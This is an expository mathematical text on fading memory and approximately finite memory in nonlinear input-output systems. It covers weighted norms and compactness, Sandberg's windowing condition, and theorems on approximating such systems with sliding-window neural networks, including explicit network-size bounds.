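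The set of inputs in this example is compact because it has a single member, u₀. Compactness and continuity are therefore not enough for approximation over all time. This one input produces infinitely many pasts, including the receding tents v₁, v₂, v₃, …, and the approximator has to be accurate on all of them. Approximation is possible up to a fixed time T, because a window of length T + 1 always reaches back to the start of the tent, and the largest value in the window is the correct output.

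### A distance that discounts the past

Boyd and Chua solve the problem by changing how they measure the distance between two pasts. They choose a weighting function w(s), where s is the time elapsed since the input. It is positive, never exceeds 1, and decreases to zero as s grows. The weighted norm of a past v is

‖v‖_w = the supremum of |v(t)| w(−t) over all t ≤ 0.

Two pasts are close in this norm if they nearly agree over recent times, even if they differ considerably in the distant past.

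A causal, time-invariant map F has **fading memory** on a set of inputs if, for some weighting function w, its functional F₀ is continuous in the weighted norm on the pasts of those inputs. That is, for every past u and every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that |F₀(u) − F₀(v)| < ε for every past v with ‖u − v‖_w < δ.

This condition is stronger than ordinary continuity. Since w is at most 1, two pasts that are close in the ordinary sense are also close in the weighted norm, but the converse is false. With w(s) = 1/(1 + s), for example, the weighted norm of the tent vₙ is at most 1/n, because the whole tent lies at least n − 1 units back. The tents therefore converge to the zero signal in the weighted norm. The peak-hold functional equals 1 on every tent and 0 on the zero signal, so it is not continuous in this norm. The same is true for any other weighting function.

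The leaky average does have fading memory. Its weight at lag s is 0.1 × 0.9^s. Take w(s) = 0.9^(s/2), which falls more slowly. If the weighted distance between two pasts is δ, then they differ by at most δ/0.9^(s/2) at lag s. The outputs then differ by at most

0.1 δ (1 + 0.9^(1/2) + 0.9 + 0.9^(3/2) + …) ≈ 1.95 δ.

The corresponding sum is infinite if the weighting function falls faster than the system's own weights, as w(s) = 0.5^s does. But the leaky average still has fading memory for this w if its inputs stay between −1 and 1. Inputs from 36 or more steps ago have a total weight of about 0.0225, so they can change the output by at most 0.045. If two pasts differ by less than 0.05 at each of the 36 most recent steps, their outputs differ by less than 0.1. A weighted distance below about 1.5 × 10⁻¹² guarantees outputs this close, whereas with w(s) = 0.9^(s/2) a distance of 0.05 is small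 enough.

Grigoryeva and Ortega prove in general that, for bounded inputs in discrete time, a map that has fading memory for one weighting function has it for all of them. We therefore can't infer how quickly a system forgets from the fact that it has fading memory. For example, the leaky average has fading memory, and so does a weighted average whose weight at lag s is 1/((s+1)(s+2)). The weights in this second average add up to 1, and the inputs from n or more steps ago have a total weight of 1/(n+1). This total takes 9,999 steps to fall to 0.0001, while the leaky average gets there in 88.

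### The compactness lemma

In the weighted norm, a large and shift-closed set of signals becomes compact. Boyd and Chua call this lemma the key to their results.

The set of all signals on t ≤ 0 with values between −M₁ and M₁ and slope at most M₂ in magnitude is compact in the weighted norm for every weighting function w.

To prove it, take any sequence of signals in the set. On the interval [−1, 0] the signals are bounded and equicontinuous, so by the Arzelà-Ascoli theorem some subsequence converges uniformly there. The same argument on [−2, 0] gives a further subsequence that converges uniformly on that interval. Repeating this gives nested subsequences, the k-th of which converges uniformly on [−k, 0]. Each limit extends the previous one, so together they define a signal u* on the whole past. This signal satisfies the same bounds on size and slope, so it belongs to the set.

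The subsequences in the list may each fail to converge on some interval, but a diagonal sequence converges on all of them. It consists of one member from the first subsequence, a later member from the second, a still later member from the third, and so on. From its k-th member onwards, it lies inside the k-th subsequence, so it converges uniformly to u* on [−k, 0] for every k.

Members of the diagonal sequence may still be far from u* in the distant past, but two signals in the set never differ by more than 2M₁. Given ε > 0, choose k so large that 2M₁w(k) < ε. Differences from more than k units ago then contribute less than ε to the weighted distance. The convergence is uniform on [−k, 0], so all sufficiently late members of the sequence are within ε of u* there. The diagonal sequence therefore converges to u* in the weighted norm.

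For example, let M₁ = 1 and w(s) = 1/(1 + s). Any two signals in the set that differ by less than 0.01 over the last 200 units of time are within 0.01 of each other in the weighted norm, since 2/201 is less than 0.01.

A fading-memory functional is thus a continuous function on a compact set, so the Stone-Weierstrass theorem applies to it. The set is also closed under shifts, so an approximation to the functional holds at every output time. Boyd and Chua used this to obtain Volterra series that are accurate for all time. *Fading memory and the convolution theorem* (Ortega and Rossmannek, 2024) describes compactness as the main mathematical benefit of fading memory.

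Compactness also strengthens the property in the definition, which lets δ depend on the past u as well as on ε. As Bainier and colleagues point out, a continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so for each ε, one δ works for every u in the lemma's set.

Similar results hold for other distances. *Kernel Modelling of Fading Memory Systems* (2024) extends the lemma to weighted norms based on integrals of |u|^p. In *A Scale-Space Theory of Memory*, Wu and Sepulchre (2026) bound the integrals of u² and of the squared slope instead of the largest magnitudes of u and its slope. The resulting set of inputs is compact in a weighted L² distance but not in the ordinary one, because a tent-shaped input keeps the same L² norm however far it moves away in time.

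### Why discrete time needs only boundedness

The slope limit excludes signals such as sin(nt) for n = 1, 2, 3, …, which oscillate faster and faster. These signals fail to converge even on [−1, 0], where the weight is too large to make their differences negligible. Discrete-time signals have no values between steps, so they cannot oscillate arbitrarily fast. Boyd and Chua show that the set of all sequences with values between −M₁ and M₁ is compact in the weighted norm.

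The proof is simpler than in continuous time. The values at time 0 lie in a closed, bounded interval, so they converge along some subsequence. A further subsequence makes the values at time −1 converge, and so on for earlier times. The diagonal sequence converges at every time, and the weight again keeps differences in the distant past small.

The inputs must still be bounded. For each n, consider the input that equals 1/w(n) at time −n and zero at all other times. As n grows, the value at any fixed time is eventually zero, so the only possible limit is the zero sequence. But each input has weighted norm 1, because the weight w(n) cancels the value 1/w(n), so the inputs do not converge to zero in that norm.

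Each input value must also come from a finite-dimensional space, or at least from a compact set. If the values are vectors with infinitely many coordinates, the input at time 0 alone could be any of infinitely many perpendicular unit vectors, no two of which are close together.

### Fading memory in linear systems

A linear system with fading memory has a simple form. In discrete time, Boyd and Chua prove that a linear, causal, time-invariant map on bounded sequences has fading memory exactly when it is a convolution,

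y(t) = Σ h(s) u(t−s), summed over lags s = 0, 1, 2, …,

with Σ |h(s)| finite. Engineers had commonly assumed that continuity was enough for such a formula.

The counterexample uses a rule that assigns a number to every bounded sequence, including those with no limit in the distant past. When the limit exists, the rule returns it. The rule is linear, and the number is never larger than the largest absolute value in the sequence, so a map that outputs this number at every time is continuous. The map outputs zero for a single pulse, so every h(s) in a convolution formula for it would have to be zero, and the formula would give zero for every input. But the map outputs 1 for a constant input of 1. Boyd and Chua consider such a system unlikely to occur in engineering.

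Ortega and Rossmannek study a weaker condition, the minimal fading memory property. It requires that, for each input history separately, the output converges to its true value as one keeps more of the recent inputs and sets the rest to zero. For linear functionals whose output consists of finitely many numbers, this property and continuity in each input value already imply a convolution formula.

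For nonlinear systems, the minimal property is much weaker than fading memory. For example, the map that outputs the largest absolute value so far has the minimal property, because every past contains a value within ε of the supremum, and a window that includes this value is long enough. But the required window length depends on the past, and it grows without limit for the receding tents.

### From Volterra to Boyd and Chua

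The idea is much older than the 1985 definition. Boyd and Chua quote Vito Volterra, who called it an "extremely natural postulate" that the influence of an input gradually fades out. They also quote Norbert Wiener, who considered only networks whose output is "asymptotically independent of the remote past input". They found Volterra's version close to their own but too unclear to serve as a definition.

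According to Bainier and colleagues, the first rigorous formulation of fading memory came from Bernard Coleman's work on materials such as polymers, whose stress depends on their history of deformation. In *An Approximation Theorem for Functionals, with Applications in Continuum Mechanics*, Coleman and Noll (1960) weighted the past by an "influence function" and defined fading memory as continuity in the resulting norm. One of their norms is the weighted supremum that Boyd and Chua used 25 years later.

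Coleman and Noll wanted to approximate slow processes rather than all inputs in a large set. They replaced a history g(s) with the slower history g(αs) and let α shrink to zero. If the functional is smooth enough near the zero history, a polynomial in the history's derivatives at the present moment then approximates the functional's value. This result explains why the classical theory of viscous fluids, in which stress depends only on the current rate of deformation, works for slow flows of fluids with memory.

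In *On the General Theory of Fading Memory* (1968), Coleman and Mizel objected that no experiment can determine the influence function, and they derived much of the theory from general requirements on the norm. One requirement is that a constant history have a finite norm, which the ordinary L² norm on an infinite past does not satisfy.

This work strongly influenced mechanics, but Bainier and colleagues report that researchers in control and signal processing largely overlooked it until Boyd and Chua rediscovered the idea. Their 1985 definition requires inputs that extend infinitely far into the past, whereas many models and experiments start at a definite time. This led Irwin Sandberg to reformulate fading memory for signals that begin at time zero.

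## What does approximately finite memory require?

In *Structure theorems for nonlinear systems* (1991), Sandberg expressed the idea of a fading past without using a weighting function. His condition limits how much the output may change when the distant past of the input is replaced with zeros.

### The windowing operator

In discrete time, with signals that start at t = 0, the windowing operator W_{t,m} keeps the input at time t and the m inputs before it, and sets everything else to zero:

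(W_{t,m}u)(τ) = u(τ) if t − m ≤ τ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

For example, if u = (5, 3, 8, 2, 7, …), then W_{3,1}u = (0, 0, 8, 2, 0, …). A causal map's output at time t does not depend on inputs after t, so any change in that output comes from removing past inputs.

**Approximately finite memory.** A map F has approximately finite memory on a set M of inputs if, for every ε > 0, there is a window length m such that

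|(Fu)(t) − (F W_{t,m}u)(t)| ≤ ε for every u in M and every t ≥ 0.

The smallest such m is the memory length, which Hanson and Raginsky write as m*(ε).

As given in *Feedback for nonlinear system identification* (Burghi, Schoukens and Sepulchre, 2020), Sandberg's continuous-time definition also requires the inequality to hold for every window longer than some length. A longer window can have a larger error. For y(t) = u(t−1)(2|u(t−2)| − 1) with inputs between −1 and 1, a window with m = 0 gives an output of zero, which is wrong by at most 1, but m = 1 gives −u(t−1), which can be wrong by 2. If windowing an input in M always gives another input in M, lengthening the window can at most double the worst-case error. Applying the short window after the longer one gives the same input as applying the short window alone, so the outputs for the original and long-windowed inputs are both within ε of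 the output for the short-windowed input. Under this condition, the two definitions describe the same maps, although guaranteeing an error of at most ε under Sandberg's definition may require a memory length that achieves ε/2 under the other.

### One window length for every input and time

The window length m may depend on ε but not on the input or the time t. If m could depend on t, every causal map on signals that start at time zero would qualify, because a window of length m = t reaches back to the start. This would include the running total, even though its errors can accumulate without limit.

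Letting m depend on the input is a subtler mistake. Consider a tank of clear water in which, at each step, someone replaces a fraction u(t) of the contents with dye. The dyed fraction is

y(t) = (1 − u(t)) y(t−1) + u(t).

If the inputs are constant signals with values c between 0 and 1, the true output at time t is 1 − (1−c)^(t+1), and the windowed output from time m onwards is 1 − (1−c)^(m+1). The error is always below (1−c)^(m+1), so for any positive tolerance, each constant input has a window length that works at all times. A tolerance of 0.01 requires m = 43 when c = 0.1 and m = 458 when c = 0.01, and the required length grows without limit as c approaches zero.

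No single window network can approximate this map closely on the whole set, although an accurate network exists for each individual input. From time m onwards, the network receives m + 1 copies of c, so its output stays constant while the true output rises from 1 − (1−c)^(m+1) towards 1. The network's largest error is therefore at least (1−c)^(m+1)/2, which is close to 1/2 when c is small.

### How long is the memory?

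For the leaky average with inputs between −1 and 1, windowing removes the inputs at lags m+1, m+2, and so on. Their weights add up to

(1−λ)(λ^(m+1) + λ^(m+2) + …) = λ^(m+1).

The constant input 1 produces errors arbitrarily close to this at late times, so m*(ε) is the smallest m for which λ^(m+1) ≤ ε. The table compares two leaky averages with the average whose weight at lag s is 1/((s+1)(s+2)). For that average, the removed weights sum to 1/(m+2).

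| System | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky average, λ = 0.9 | 43 | 65 | 87 |
| Leaky average, λ = 0.99 | 458 | 687 | 916 |
| Weights 1/((s+1)(s+2)) | 98 | 998 | 9,998 |

Each extra decimal place of accuracy requires 22 more steps of memory for the first system and 229 more for the second. For the third, it requires a window about ten times as long. The third system's memory is much shorter than the second's at a tolerance of 0.01 but much longer at 0.0001, so a single number cannot describe how long a system's memory is.

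None of these systems has exactly finite memory, which would require m*(0) to be finite, so that some window causes no error. A plain average of the last ten inputs does have it, with m*(0) = 9. Hanson and Raginsky note that a causal, time-invariant map has exactly finite memory when its output is a fixed function f(u(t−m), …, u(t)) with f(0, …, 0) = 0. Approximating the map then only requires approximating f. For a large family of such maps, Sandberg's *Time-delay polynomial networks and rates of approximation* (1998) gives upper and lower bounds, differing only by a constant factor, on the error of polynomials of a given degree.

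F has approximately finite memory if and only if maps with exactly finite memory can approximate it arbitrarily well. If F has approximately finite memory, then for any ε > 0 there is an m for which the map with output (F W_{t,m}u)(t) at time t stays within ε of F, and this map uses only m + 1 inputs. Conversely, suppose that G has exactly finite memory with window m and is within ε of F on a set that contains the windowed versions of its signals. Windowing the input does not change G's output at time t, so it changes F's by at most 2ε.

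### A property of a map and its inputs

Whether a system meets the condition depends on the set of inputs. If the inputs to the leaky average with λ = 0.9 can be as large as 10, the error is up to 10 × 0.9^(m+1), and a tolerance of 0.01 requires m = 65 instead of 43. If the inputs have no upper bound, no window is long enough, because a large enough input just outside the window can change the output by any amount.

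For a nonlinear map, enlarging the set of inputs can destroy approximately finite memory, not just lengthen the window needed. For example, suppose a fuse outputs 0 until the current first exceeds 10 amps, and 1 from then on. For currents up to 10 amps, its memory length is zero at every tolerance. If the set also includes a single pulse of 11 amps, the fuse no longer has approximately finite memory. However long the window is, the pulse eventually leaves it, and the windowed output is then 0 while the true output is still 1.

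The condition does not involve the equations inside the system. Boyd and Chua say the same of fading memory, and add that a system need not have a realisation as state equations. For example, we can add a second state to the leaky average, with the update x₂(t+1) = 2x₂(t) + u(t), and leave it out of the output. This state can grow exponentially, but m*(0.01) is still 43.

One physical device can also have several input-output maps. Burghi and colleagues consider the FitzHugh-Nagumo circuit, a simple model of a neuron, with injected current as the input and voltage as the output. With no current, the circuit has an unstable equilibrium at zero. A brief pulse pushes it into a stable oscillation that continues after the pulse ends. Once the pulse has left the window, the windowed input is zero and so is the output computed from it, but the circuit is still oscillating, so no window length works.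 Burghi and colleagues then set the current to k(v_r − v), where v is the measured voltage and v_r is a reference voltage chosen by the experimenter. When k is large enough, the map from v_r to v has approximately finite memory. The same principle underlies the voltage clamp, a standard experiment in neurophysiology.

### Why the missing past becomes zero

Any fixed past would remove the influence of old inputs, but zeros have a technical advantage. Let F_m(x₀, …, xₘ) be the output of F at time m when the inputs at times 0 to m are x₀, …, xₘ. At a later time t, the windowed input is zero until t − m, so it is a delayed copy of a signal that starts at time 0. By time invariance,

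(F W_{t,m}u)(t) = F_m(u(t−m), …, u(t)).

The same formula holds for t < m if we treat inputs before time 0 as zeros, so the windowed output is the same function of m + 1 numbers at every time t.

On the set of all inputs between −R and R, the condition does not otherwise give zero a special role. If two inputs u and v agree over a window, their windowed signals are identical, so their outputs differ by at most 2ε. Conversely, if inputs that agree over a window always have close outputs, comparing u with its windowed signal gives Sandberg's condition. Ortega and Rossmannek (2025), in *Echoes of the past*, describe a related property of state-space systems called input forgetting, in which the states that result from two different histories converge once the inputs are the same. In the uniform version, the rate of convergence is the same for all histories and all later inputs. *Differentiable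 reservoir computing* (2019) proves that every causal, time-invariant map with fading memory on uniformly bounded inputs has uniform input forgetting.

On smaller sets, comparing two inputs from the set can be too weak a test. Two constant signals that agree at one moment agree at every moment, so the dye tank with constant inputs would pass the test with m = 0, even though no window network can approximate it. Sandberg's condition excludes the tank because it also involves the windowed signals, which are not constant.

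The map must therefore be defined on signals that contain zeros, and these signals may not be physically meaningful. If the input is an absolute temperature between 280 and 300 kelvin, a stretch of zeros describes a device at absolute zero. Measuring the input as a deviation from 290 kelvin avoids the problem, provided the output is also measured as a deviation from its steady value at 290 kelvin.

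### Jumps in continuous time

The continuous-time operator W_{t,η} keeps the input from time t − η to time t and sets the rest to zero. For the low-pass filter τ dy/dt = −y + u with inputs between −1 and 1, the windowing error is at most e^(−η/τ), so a tolerance of 0.01 needs a window of about 4.6τ.

Cutting a continuous signal usually creates a jump. If u is 1 at time t − η, the windowed signal jumps from 0 to 1 there. This jump puts the windowed signal outside Boyd and Chua's set of signals with limited slope, and a map defined only on continuous signals is not defined for it.

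Whether a map has approximately finite memory can depend on how one extends it to signals with jumps. Consider a detector that outputs 0 until its input first jumps, and 1 from then on. On continuous inputs that start at 0, it gives the same output as a map that always outputs zero. But if an input rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and stays there, every window that begins after the rise has a jump at its start, so the windowed output is 1 while the true output is 0. The detector therefore lacks approximately finite memory on these inputs, even though the map that always outputs zero has it.

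Sandberg's theory avoids undefined outputs by starting with a larger set of inputs. In the version that Burghi and colleagues use, this set contains all functions on [0, ∞) that stay within a fixed bound, continuous or not. Windowing never takes a signal out of this set, but the set lacks the compactness that the slope limit provided.

Approximation on such sets therefore needed separate theorems. *Approximation of myopic systems whose inputs need not be continuous* (Sandberg and Xu, 1998) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for approximating a map by a linear system with memory followed by a memoryless nonlinear function. "Myopic" maps have a form of fading memory but need not be causal, which suits image processing, where the output at one pixel may depend on the pixels all around it. *Separation Conditions, Myopic Maps, and Criteria for Uniform Approximation of Input-Output Maps*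 (Sandberg, 1999) adds a result for continuous-time systems whose inputs may have jumps.

### From the half-line to the whole line

Approximately finite memory makes it possible to pass from Sandberg's setting, where signals start at time zero, to Boyd and Chua's, where they extend infinitely into the past. Take a bounded discrete-time input u defined at all integers, set it to zero before time −n, and let yₙ(t) be the resulting output of F, with the clock shifted so that F receives its first input at time 0. When n is at least m − t, the last m + 1 inputs no longer depend on n. Each such yₙ(t) is therefore within ε of F_m(u(t−m), …, u(t)), so any two of them differ by at most 2ε. Since ε is arbitrary, yₙ(t) converges as n grows, and the limit defines a map on inputs defined at all integers.

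For the leaky average, this limit is the sum over all past inputs. The running total has no limit, because with a constant input of 1, its value at time 0 is n + 1, which grows without bound as the start moves back.

Sandberg (1992), in *Approximately-finite memory and input-output maps*, proved that a certain extension of this kind exists and is unique, and used it to study a system's long-run response. For example, under suitable conditions, the output approaches a limit whenever the input does. In discrete time, if F_m is continuous, this happens because once the input has settled near c, every recent window is close to (c, …, c), so the output stays near F_m(c, …, c). Similarly, a periodic input eventually produces an almost periodic output. Burghi and colleagues use this in experiments to average noisy measurements over several periods.

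The extensions also allow Boyd and Chua's theorem on Volterra series to be applied to many systems whose signals start at time zero. Sandberg showed this for discrete time in *Z(+) fading memory and extensions of input-output maps* (2001) and for continuous time in *R+ fading memory and extensions of input-output maps* (2002).

### Continuity is a separate condition

A map can have a short memory and still be hard to approximate. The switch that outputs 1 when u(t) > 0 and 0 otherwise has a memory length of zero. But a network with a continuous activation function computes a continuous function, which cannot jump from 0 to 1 at u(t) = 0, so its largest error is at least 1/2.

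The theorems therefore assume continuity separately. *Approximation theorems for discrete-time systems* (Sandberg, 1991) assumes that the map is causal and time-invariant and satisfies a continuity condition and an approximately-finite-memory condition. Hanson and Raginsky require each function F_t to be continuous on the cube of inputs between −R and R. Let ω_t(δ) be the modulus of continuity of F_t.

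Continuity does not imply approximately finite memory either. Every F_t of the running total is continuous, but ω_t(δ) = (t+1)δ, so the total becomes more sensitive over time. Approximately finite memory rules out this growth. For t > m, the outputs for two inputs within δ of each other differ by at most 2ε + ω_m(δ), because each output is within ε of its windowed value, and the same continuous function of m + 1 variables gives the windowed value at every such t.

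### The equivalence with fading memory

For signals that start at zero, F has fading memory with weighting function w if, for every ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that two inputs give outputs within ε of each other at time t whenever

w(t−s)|u(s) − v(s)| < δ for every s from 0 to t.

The same δ must work for all inputs in the set and all times t. Park and Sandberg (1992) proved in *Criteria for the approximation of nonlinear systems* that this condition is equivalent to Sandberg's.

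**Equivalence theorem.** Let F be a causal, time-invariant map on discrete-time inputs between −R and R. F has fading memory for some weighting function if and only if it has approximately finite memory and every F_t is continuous. In that case, F has fading memory for every weighting function.

Hanson and Raginsky's proof also shows how to convert one kind of estimate into the other. First, suppose that F has approximately finite memory and every F_t is continuous. Given ε, let m = m*(ε/3), and choose δ₀ so that changing each input by less than δ₀ changes F_m by less than ε/3. Now set δ = w(m)δ₀. If the weighted difference between u and v is below δ, they differ by less than δ/w(m) = δ₀ at each of the last m + 1 steps, because w is smallest at the oldest step in the window. The windowed outputs are therefore within ε/3 of each other. Windowing changes each true output by at most ε/3, so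 the true outputs are within ε of each other. The argument does not depend on the choice of w.

For the converse, suppose that F has fading memory for some w. Given ε, take δ from the definition and choose m with w(m)R < δ. An input and its windowed version differ only at lags greater than m, and by at most R, so their weighted difference is below δ. Their outputs are then within ε of each other, so m*(ε) ≤ m. F is also continuous, because fading memory is stronger than ordinary continuity.

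If α(δ) denotes the largest change in output that a weighted difference of δ can cause, and α⁻¹(ε) the largest weighted difference that keeps the change within ε, the two halves of the proof give

α⁻¹(ε) ≥ w(m*(ε/3)) · ω_m⁻¹(ε/3), with m = m*(ε/3),

m*(ε) ≤ the smallest m with w(m) ≤ α⁻¹(ε)/R.

Here ω_m⁻¹ is the corresponding inverse of the ordinary modulus of continuity. These bounds can be loose. For the leaky average with λ = 0.9, R = 1 and w(s) = 0.9^(s/2), a weighted difference of about 0.0051 keeps the output within 0.01. The second bound gives a window of 101 steps for this case, although 43 are enough. Since m*(0.01/3) = 54, the first bound guarantees the same accuracy only for weighted differences up to about 0.00019. Hanson and Raginsky say that the memory length and the modulus of continuity are hard to estimate in general, so a loose bound may be the only one available.

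Both conditions are also necessary for approximation by window networks. Such a network has exactly finite memory, so any map that these networks approximate uniformly over all time must have approximately finite memory. If the activation functions are continuous, each F_t is a uniform limit of continuous functions and is therefore continuous. Park and Sandberg showed that the conditions are necessary for a broad class of approximation problems. Sandberg (1994), in *Approximately finite memory and the circle criterion*, says that the two conditions completely characterise the maps that certain simple structures can approximate uniformly.

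## How do windowing and approximation combine into one theorem?

Suppose a causal, time-invariant map has approximately finite memory and its output depends continuously on any finite list of inputs. Then one feedforward network, applied to a sliding window, can approximate the map for all time. The proof requires only the windowing formula and the classical approximation theorem for functions of finitely many variables.

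### The argument in discrete time

Let signals start at t = 0 and take values between −R and R. As before, F_m(x₀, …, xₘ) is the output of F at time m for inputs x₀, …, xₘ.

Given a tolerance ε, choose a window length m such that windowing changes the output by at most ε/2, for every input and at every time. Then choose a network f that is within ε/2 of F_m on the whole cube of vectors with m + 1 entries between −R and R. The classical theorem supplies f, because F_m is continuous and the cube is compact. At each time t, the approximator outputs f(u(t−m), …, u(t)), with zeros in place of inputs before time 0. Its error has two parts:

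|(Fu)(t) − f(u(t−m), …, u(t))| ≤ |(Fu)(t) − (F W_{t,m}u)(t)| + |(F W_{t,m}u)(t) − f(u(t−m), …, u(t))|.

The windowing error is at most ε/2. By time invariance, (F W_{t,m}u)(t) equals F_m(u(t−m), …, u(t)), so the network error is the difference between F_m and f at one point of the cube, which is less than ε/2. The total error is therefore below ε for every input and every time.

The network f approximates F only at time m. This is enough because the window at any other time, even t = 1,000,000, becomes a vector in the same cube once it is shifted back to the start of the signal. The windows from all the inputs lie in this compact set, and f is accurate on all of it. Hanson (2020) points out in *Universal Approximation of Input-Output Maps and Dynamical Systems by Neural Network Architectures* that a window network can therefore process a signal of any length, unlike an ordinary feedforward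 network, which accepts inputs of one fixed length.

Without time invariance, the argument fails at the step that slides the windows back. For example, the map that outputs u(t) at even times and −u(t) at odd times is causal and continuous, and has memory length zero. For a constant input of 1, its output alternates between 1 and −1, while the output of a window network is constant from time m onwards. The network's largest error is therefore at least 1.

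*Universality and approximation bounds for echo state networks with random weights* (2022) uses the same reduction for signals that extend infinitely far into the past. In that setting, the largest windowing error over all times equals the largest error of a single functional over all pasts, so the problem no longer depends on time even before a network is introduced.

### Chen and Chen's theorem for systems

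Chen and Chen applied their 1993 functional theorem to systems with approximately finite memory in continuous time. Their windowing operator W_{α,a} keeps the signal from α − a to α + a and sets the rest to zero. The window is centred on α, so it includes inputs after α, which don't affect a causal system's output at α. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Differential Equations Meet Deep Neural Networks*, restate the theorem in full for vector-valued functions of n variables. For an ordinary signal in time, the theorem is as follows.

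**Systems theorem.** Let G have approximately finite memory on a set U of inputs, and suppose that

1. U contains every windowed version W_{α,a}u of every input u in U;
2. for every α and a, the pieces of the inputs on the window form a compact set, either in C[α−a, α+a] or in L^p[α−a, α+a];
3. for every α and a, (Gu)(α) is a continuous functional on that set, under the same distance.

Then for every ε > 0 there are a half-width a, sample times x₀, …, xₘ in the window, a number of units N, and real numbers cᵢ(G, α, a), ξᵢⱼ and θᵢ such that

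|(Gu)(α) − Σᵢ cᵢ(G, α, a) σ(Σⱼ ξᵢⱼ u(xⱼ) + θᵢ)| < ε for every u in U.

In the L^p version, the network receives averages over short intervals around the sample times instead of samples. The proof again splits the error into two parts. Approximately finite memory bounds the error from windowing, and the sampling argument for functionals on a compact set bounds the rest.

The coefficients cᵢ must depend on the time α because the theorem does not assume time invariance. For example, if the map outputs cos(t)·u(t), the network's output must be scaled by cos α. The theorem therefore does not by itself provide one network for all times.

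Time invariance removes the dependence on α if the input pieces from all the windows, shifted to the same interval, lie in one compact set. Inputs with values between −1 and 1 and slope at most 1 satisfy this. For the low-pass filter dy/dt = −y + u, a window reaching 5.3 units into the past gives a windowing error below 0.005. Samples 0.01 apart determine the signal to within 0.005, and the filter does not amplify this error. So a fixed weighted sum of 531 samples is within 0.01 of the true output at all times.

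Read literally, conditions 1 and 2 conflict when the inputs are continuous. If u(s) is not zero, condition 1 requires U to contain a signal that equals u just before time s and drops to zero just after it. This signal is discontinuous on any window with s in its interior, so it does not belong to C[α−a, α+a]. Both conditions can therefore hold only if U contains nothing but the zero signal. The proof still works under a weaker assumption, in which G is defined on the windowed signals but only the pieces of the original inputs must form a compact set. The L^p version avoids this conflict because its signals may jump.

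The theorem's hypotheses can be hard to check for a real system. In *Learning functionals via LSTM neural networks for predicting vessel dynamics*, del Águila Ferrandis, Chryssostomidis and colleagues (2019) used the theorem to motivate recurrent networks that predict a ship's motion from wave height. They could not guarantee that their data satisfied the continuity and compactness assumptions, and they hoped the memory was short enough but did not verify it. Compactness may be the lesser concern, because their simulated waves were sums of cosines with fixed amplitudes and frequencies and random phases. Each phase lies on a circle, so the set of all such sums is compact.

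### Sandberg's theorems

Sandberg had proved all-time theorems for discrete time two years before Chen and Chen's paper. One of them uses only weighted sums, minima and maxima. A lattice map takes a list of numbers and combines them by a fixed, finite sequence of min and max operations. For instance, |x| is the maximum of x and −x. As Hanson and Raginsky state the result, if F is causal and time-invariant, has approximately finite memory and is continuous in the sense above, then for every ε > 0 there are a window length m, an affine map A (a weighted sum plus a constant, in each component) and a lattice map ℓ such that

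|(Fu)(t) − ℓ(A(u(t−m), …, u(t)))| < ε

for every input between −R and R and every t.

Minima and maxima of affine functions are enough to approximate any continuous function g on the cube to within any ε > 0, by an argument that goes back to Marshall Stone. For any two points x and y, some affine function agrees with g at both. For fixed x, each of these functions is above g − ε in a neighbourhood of its y, and by compactness finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover the cube. The maximum of the corresponding functions is then above g − ε everywhere and equals g(x) at x, so it is below g + ε in a neighbourhood of x. As x varies, finitely many of these new neighbourhoods also cover the cube, and the minimum of the corresponding maxima is within ε of g everywhere.

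A network of rectified linear units can compute any lattice map, since

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b) and min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

Sandberg's 1991 theorem therefore already covered ReLU networks on a window, though it did not estimate their size. Sandberg also proved in the same paper that finite sums of a nonlinear function applied to weighted linear maps of the signal are dense in the shift-invariant maps with approximately finite memory. That result covers discrete or continuous signals of several variables.

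Sandberg proved the converse soon afterwards in *Uniform approximation and the circle criterion* (1993). The causal, time-invariant maps that certain simple structures can approximate uniformly are exactly those that satisfy his continuity and approximately-finite-memory conditions. For window networks, necessity follows from their exactly finite memory. It also holds for approximators that never completely forget an input, provided that they have approximately finite memory. If such an approximator G stays within ε of F and a window of length m changes G's output by at most ε, then the window changes F's output by at most 3ε, as long as the set of inputs contains the windowed signals.

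Choosing a different structure therefore cannot enlarge the class of systems one can approximate, as long as the structure's own memory fades. Park and Sandberg list lattice maps, finite Volterra series, networks with sigmoidal units, and radial basis function networks as structures that work. These differ in how large they must be for a given system and tolerance.

### How large a network is enough?

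Hanson and Raginsky proved a version of Sandberg's theorem that gives explicit network sizes. The context length of a window network is the number of past inputs it uses in addition to the current one. The width is the largest number of units in any hidden layer, and the depth is the number of layers. As before, ω_m⁻¹(ε) is the largest change in the inputs that is guaranteed to change F_m by at most ε.

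**Theorem (Hanson and Raginsky, 2019).** Let F be a causal, time-invariant map that has approximately finite memory on the inputs between −R and R, and let every F_t be continuous. Then for every ε > 0 and every γ between 0 and 1, there is a ReLU window network that stays within ε of F for all these inputs and all times, with

- context length m = m*(γε),
- width m + 2,
- depth (O(R) / ω_m⁻¹((1−γ)ε))^(m+2).

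Here O(R) stands for R times an unspecified constant. The proof is the one above, but with the tolerance split unequally, a share γ for the windowing error and 1 − γ for the network's error. For the network, Hanson and Raginsky use a theorem of Boris Hanin and Mark Sellke on the narrowest ReLU networks that can approximate every continuous function. A function of m + 1 variables needs a width of only m + 2, and any further complexity requires only more depth.

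The proof treats the first m steps separately because the window extends back before the signal starts. At a time t < m, the padded window is (0, …, 0, u(0), …, u(t)). These are also the first m + 1 values of the input delayed by m − t steps. By time invariance, the output for the delayed input at time m is (Fu)(t), so F_m has no windowing error at these times.

The approximating network need not be time-invariant. If f(0, …, 0) = 0.003, for example, the network outputs 0.003 before a delayed input arrives, whereas a time-invariant map would output zero. Subtracting the constant f(0, …, 0) from the network fixes this. Since F_m(0, …, 0) = 0, the constant is smaller than the network's share of the tolerance, so subtracting it at most doubles the network part of the error.

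The formula gives enormous numbers even for a very simple system. Take the leaky average with λ = 0.9, inputs between −1 and 1, ε = 0.01 and γ = 1/2. The windowing error must be at most 0.005. Since 0.9^51 is about 0.0046 and 0.9^50 is about 0.0052, the context length is m = 50. The weights in the window add up to slightly less than 1, so ω_m⁻¹(0.005) is almost exactly 0.005. The width is 52, and the depth is about

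(1/0.005)^52 = 200^52 ≈ 4.5 × 10^119

before constants. If the constant in O(R) were 2, the depth would be larger by a factor of 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15.

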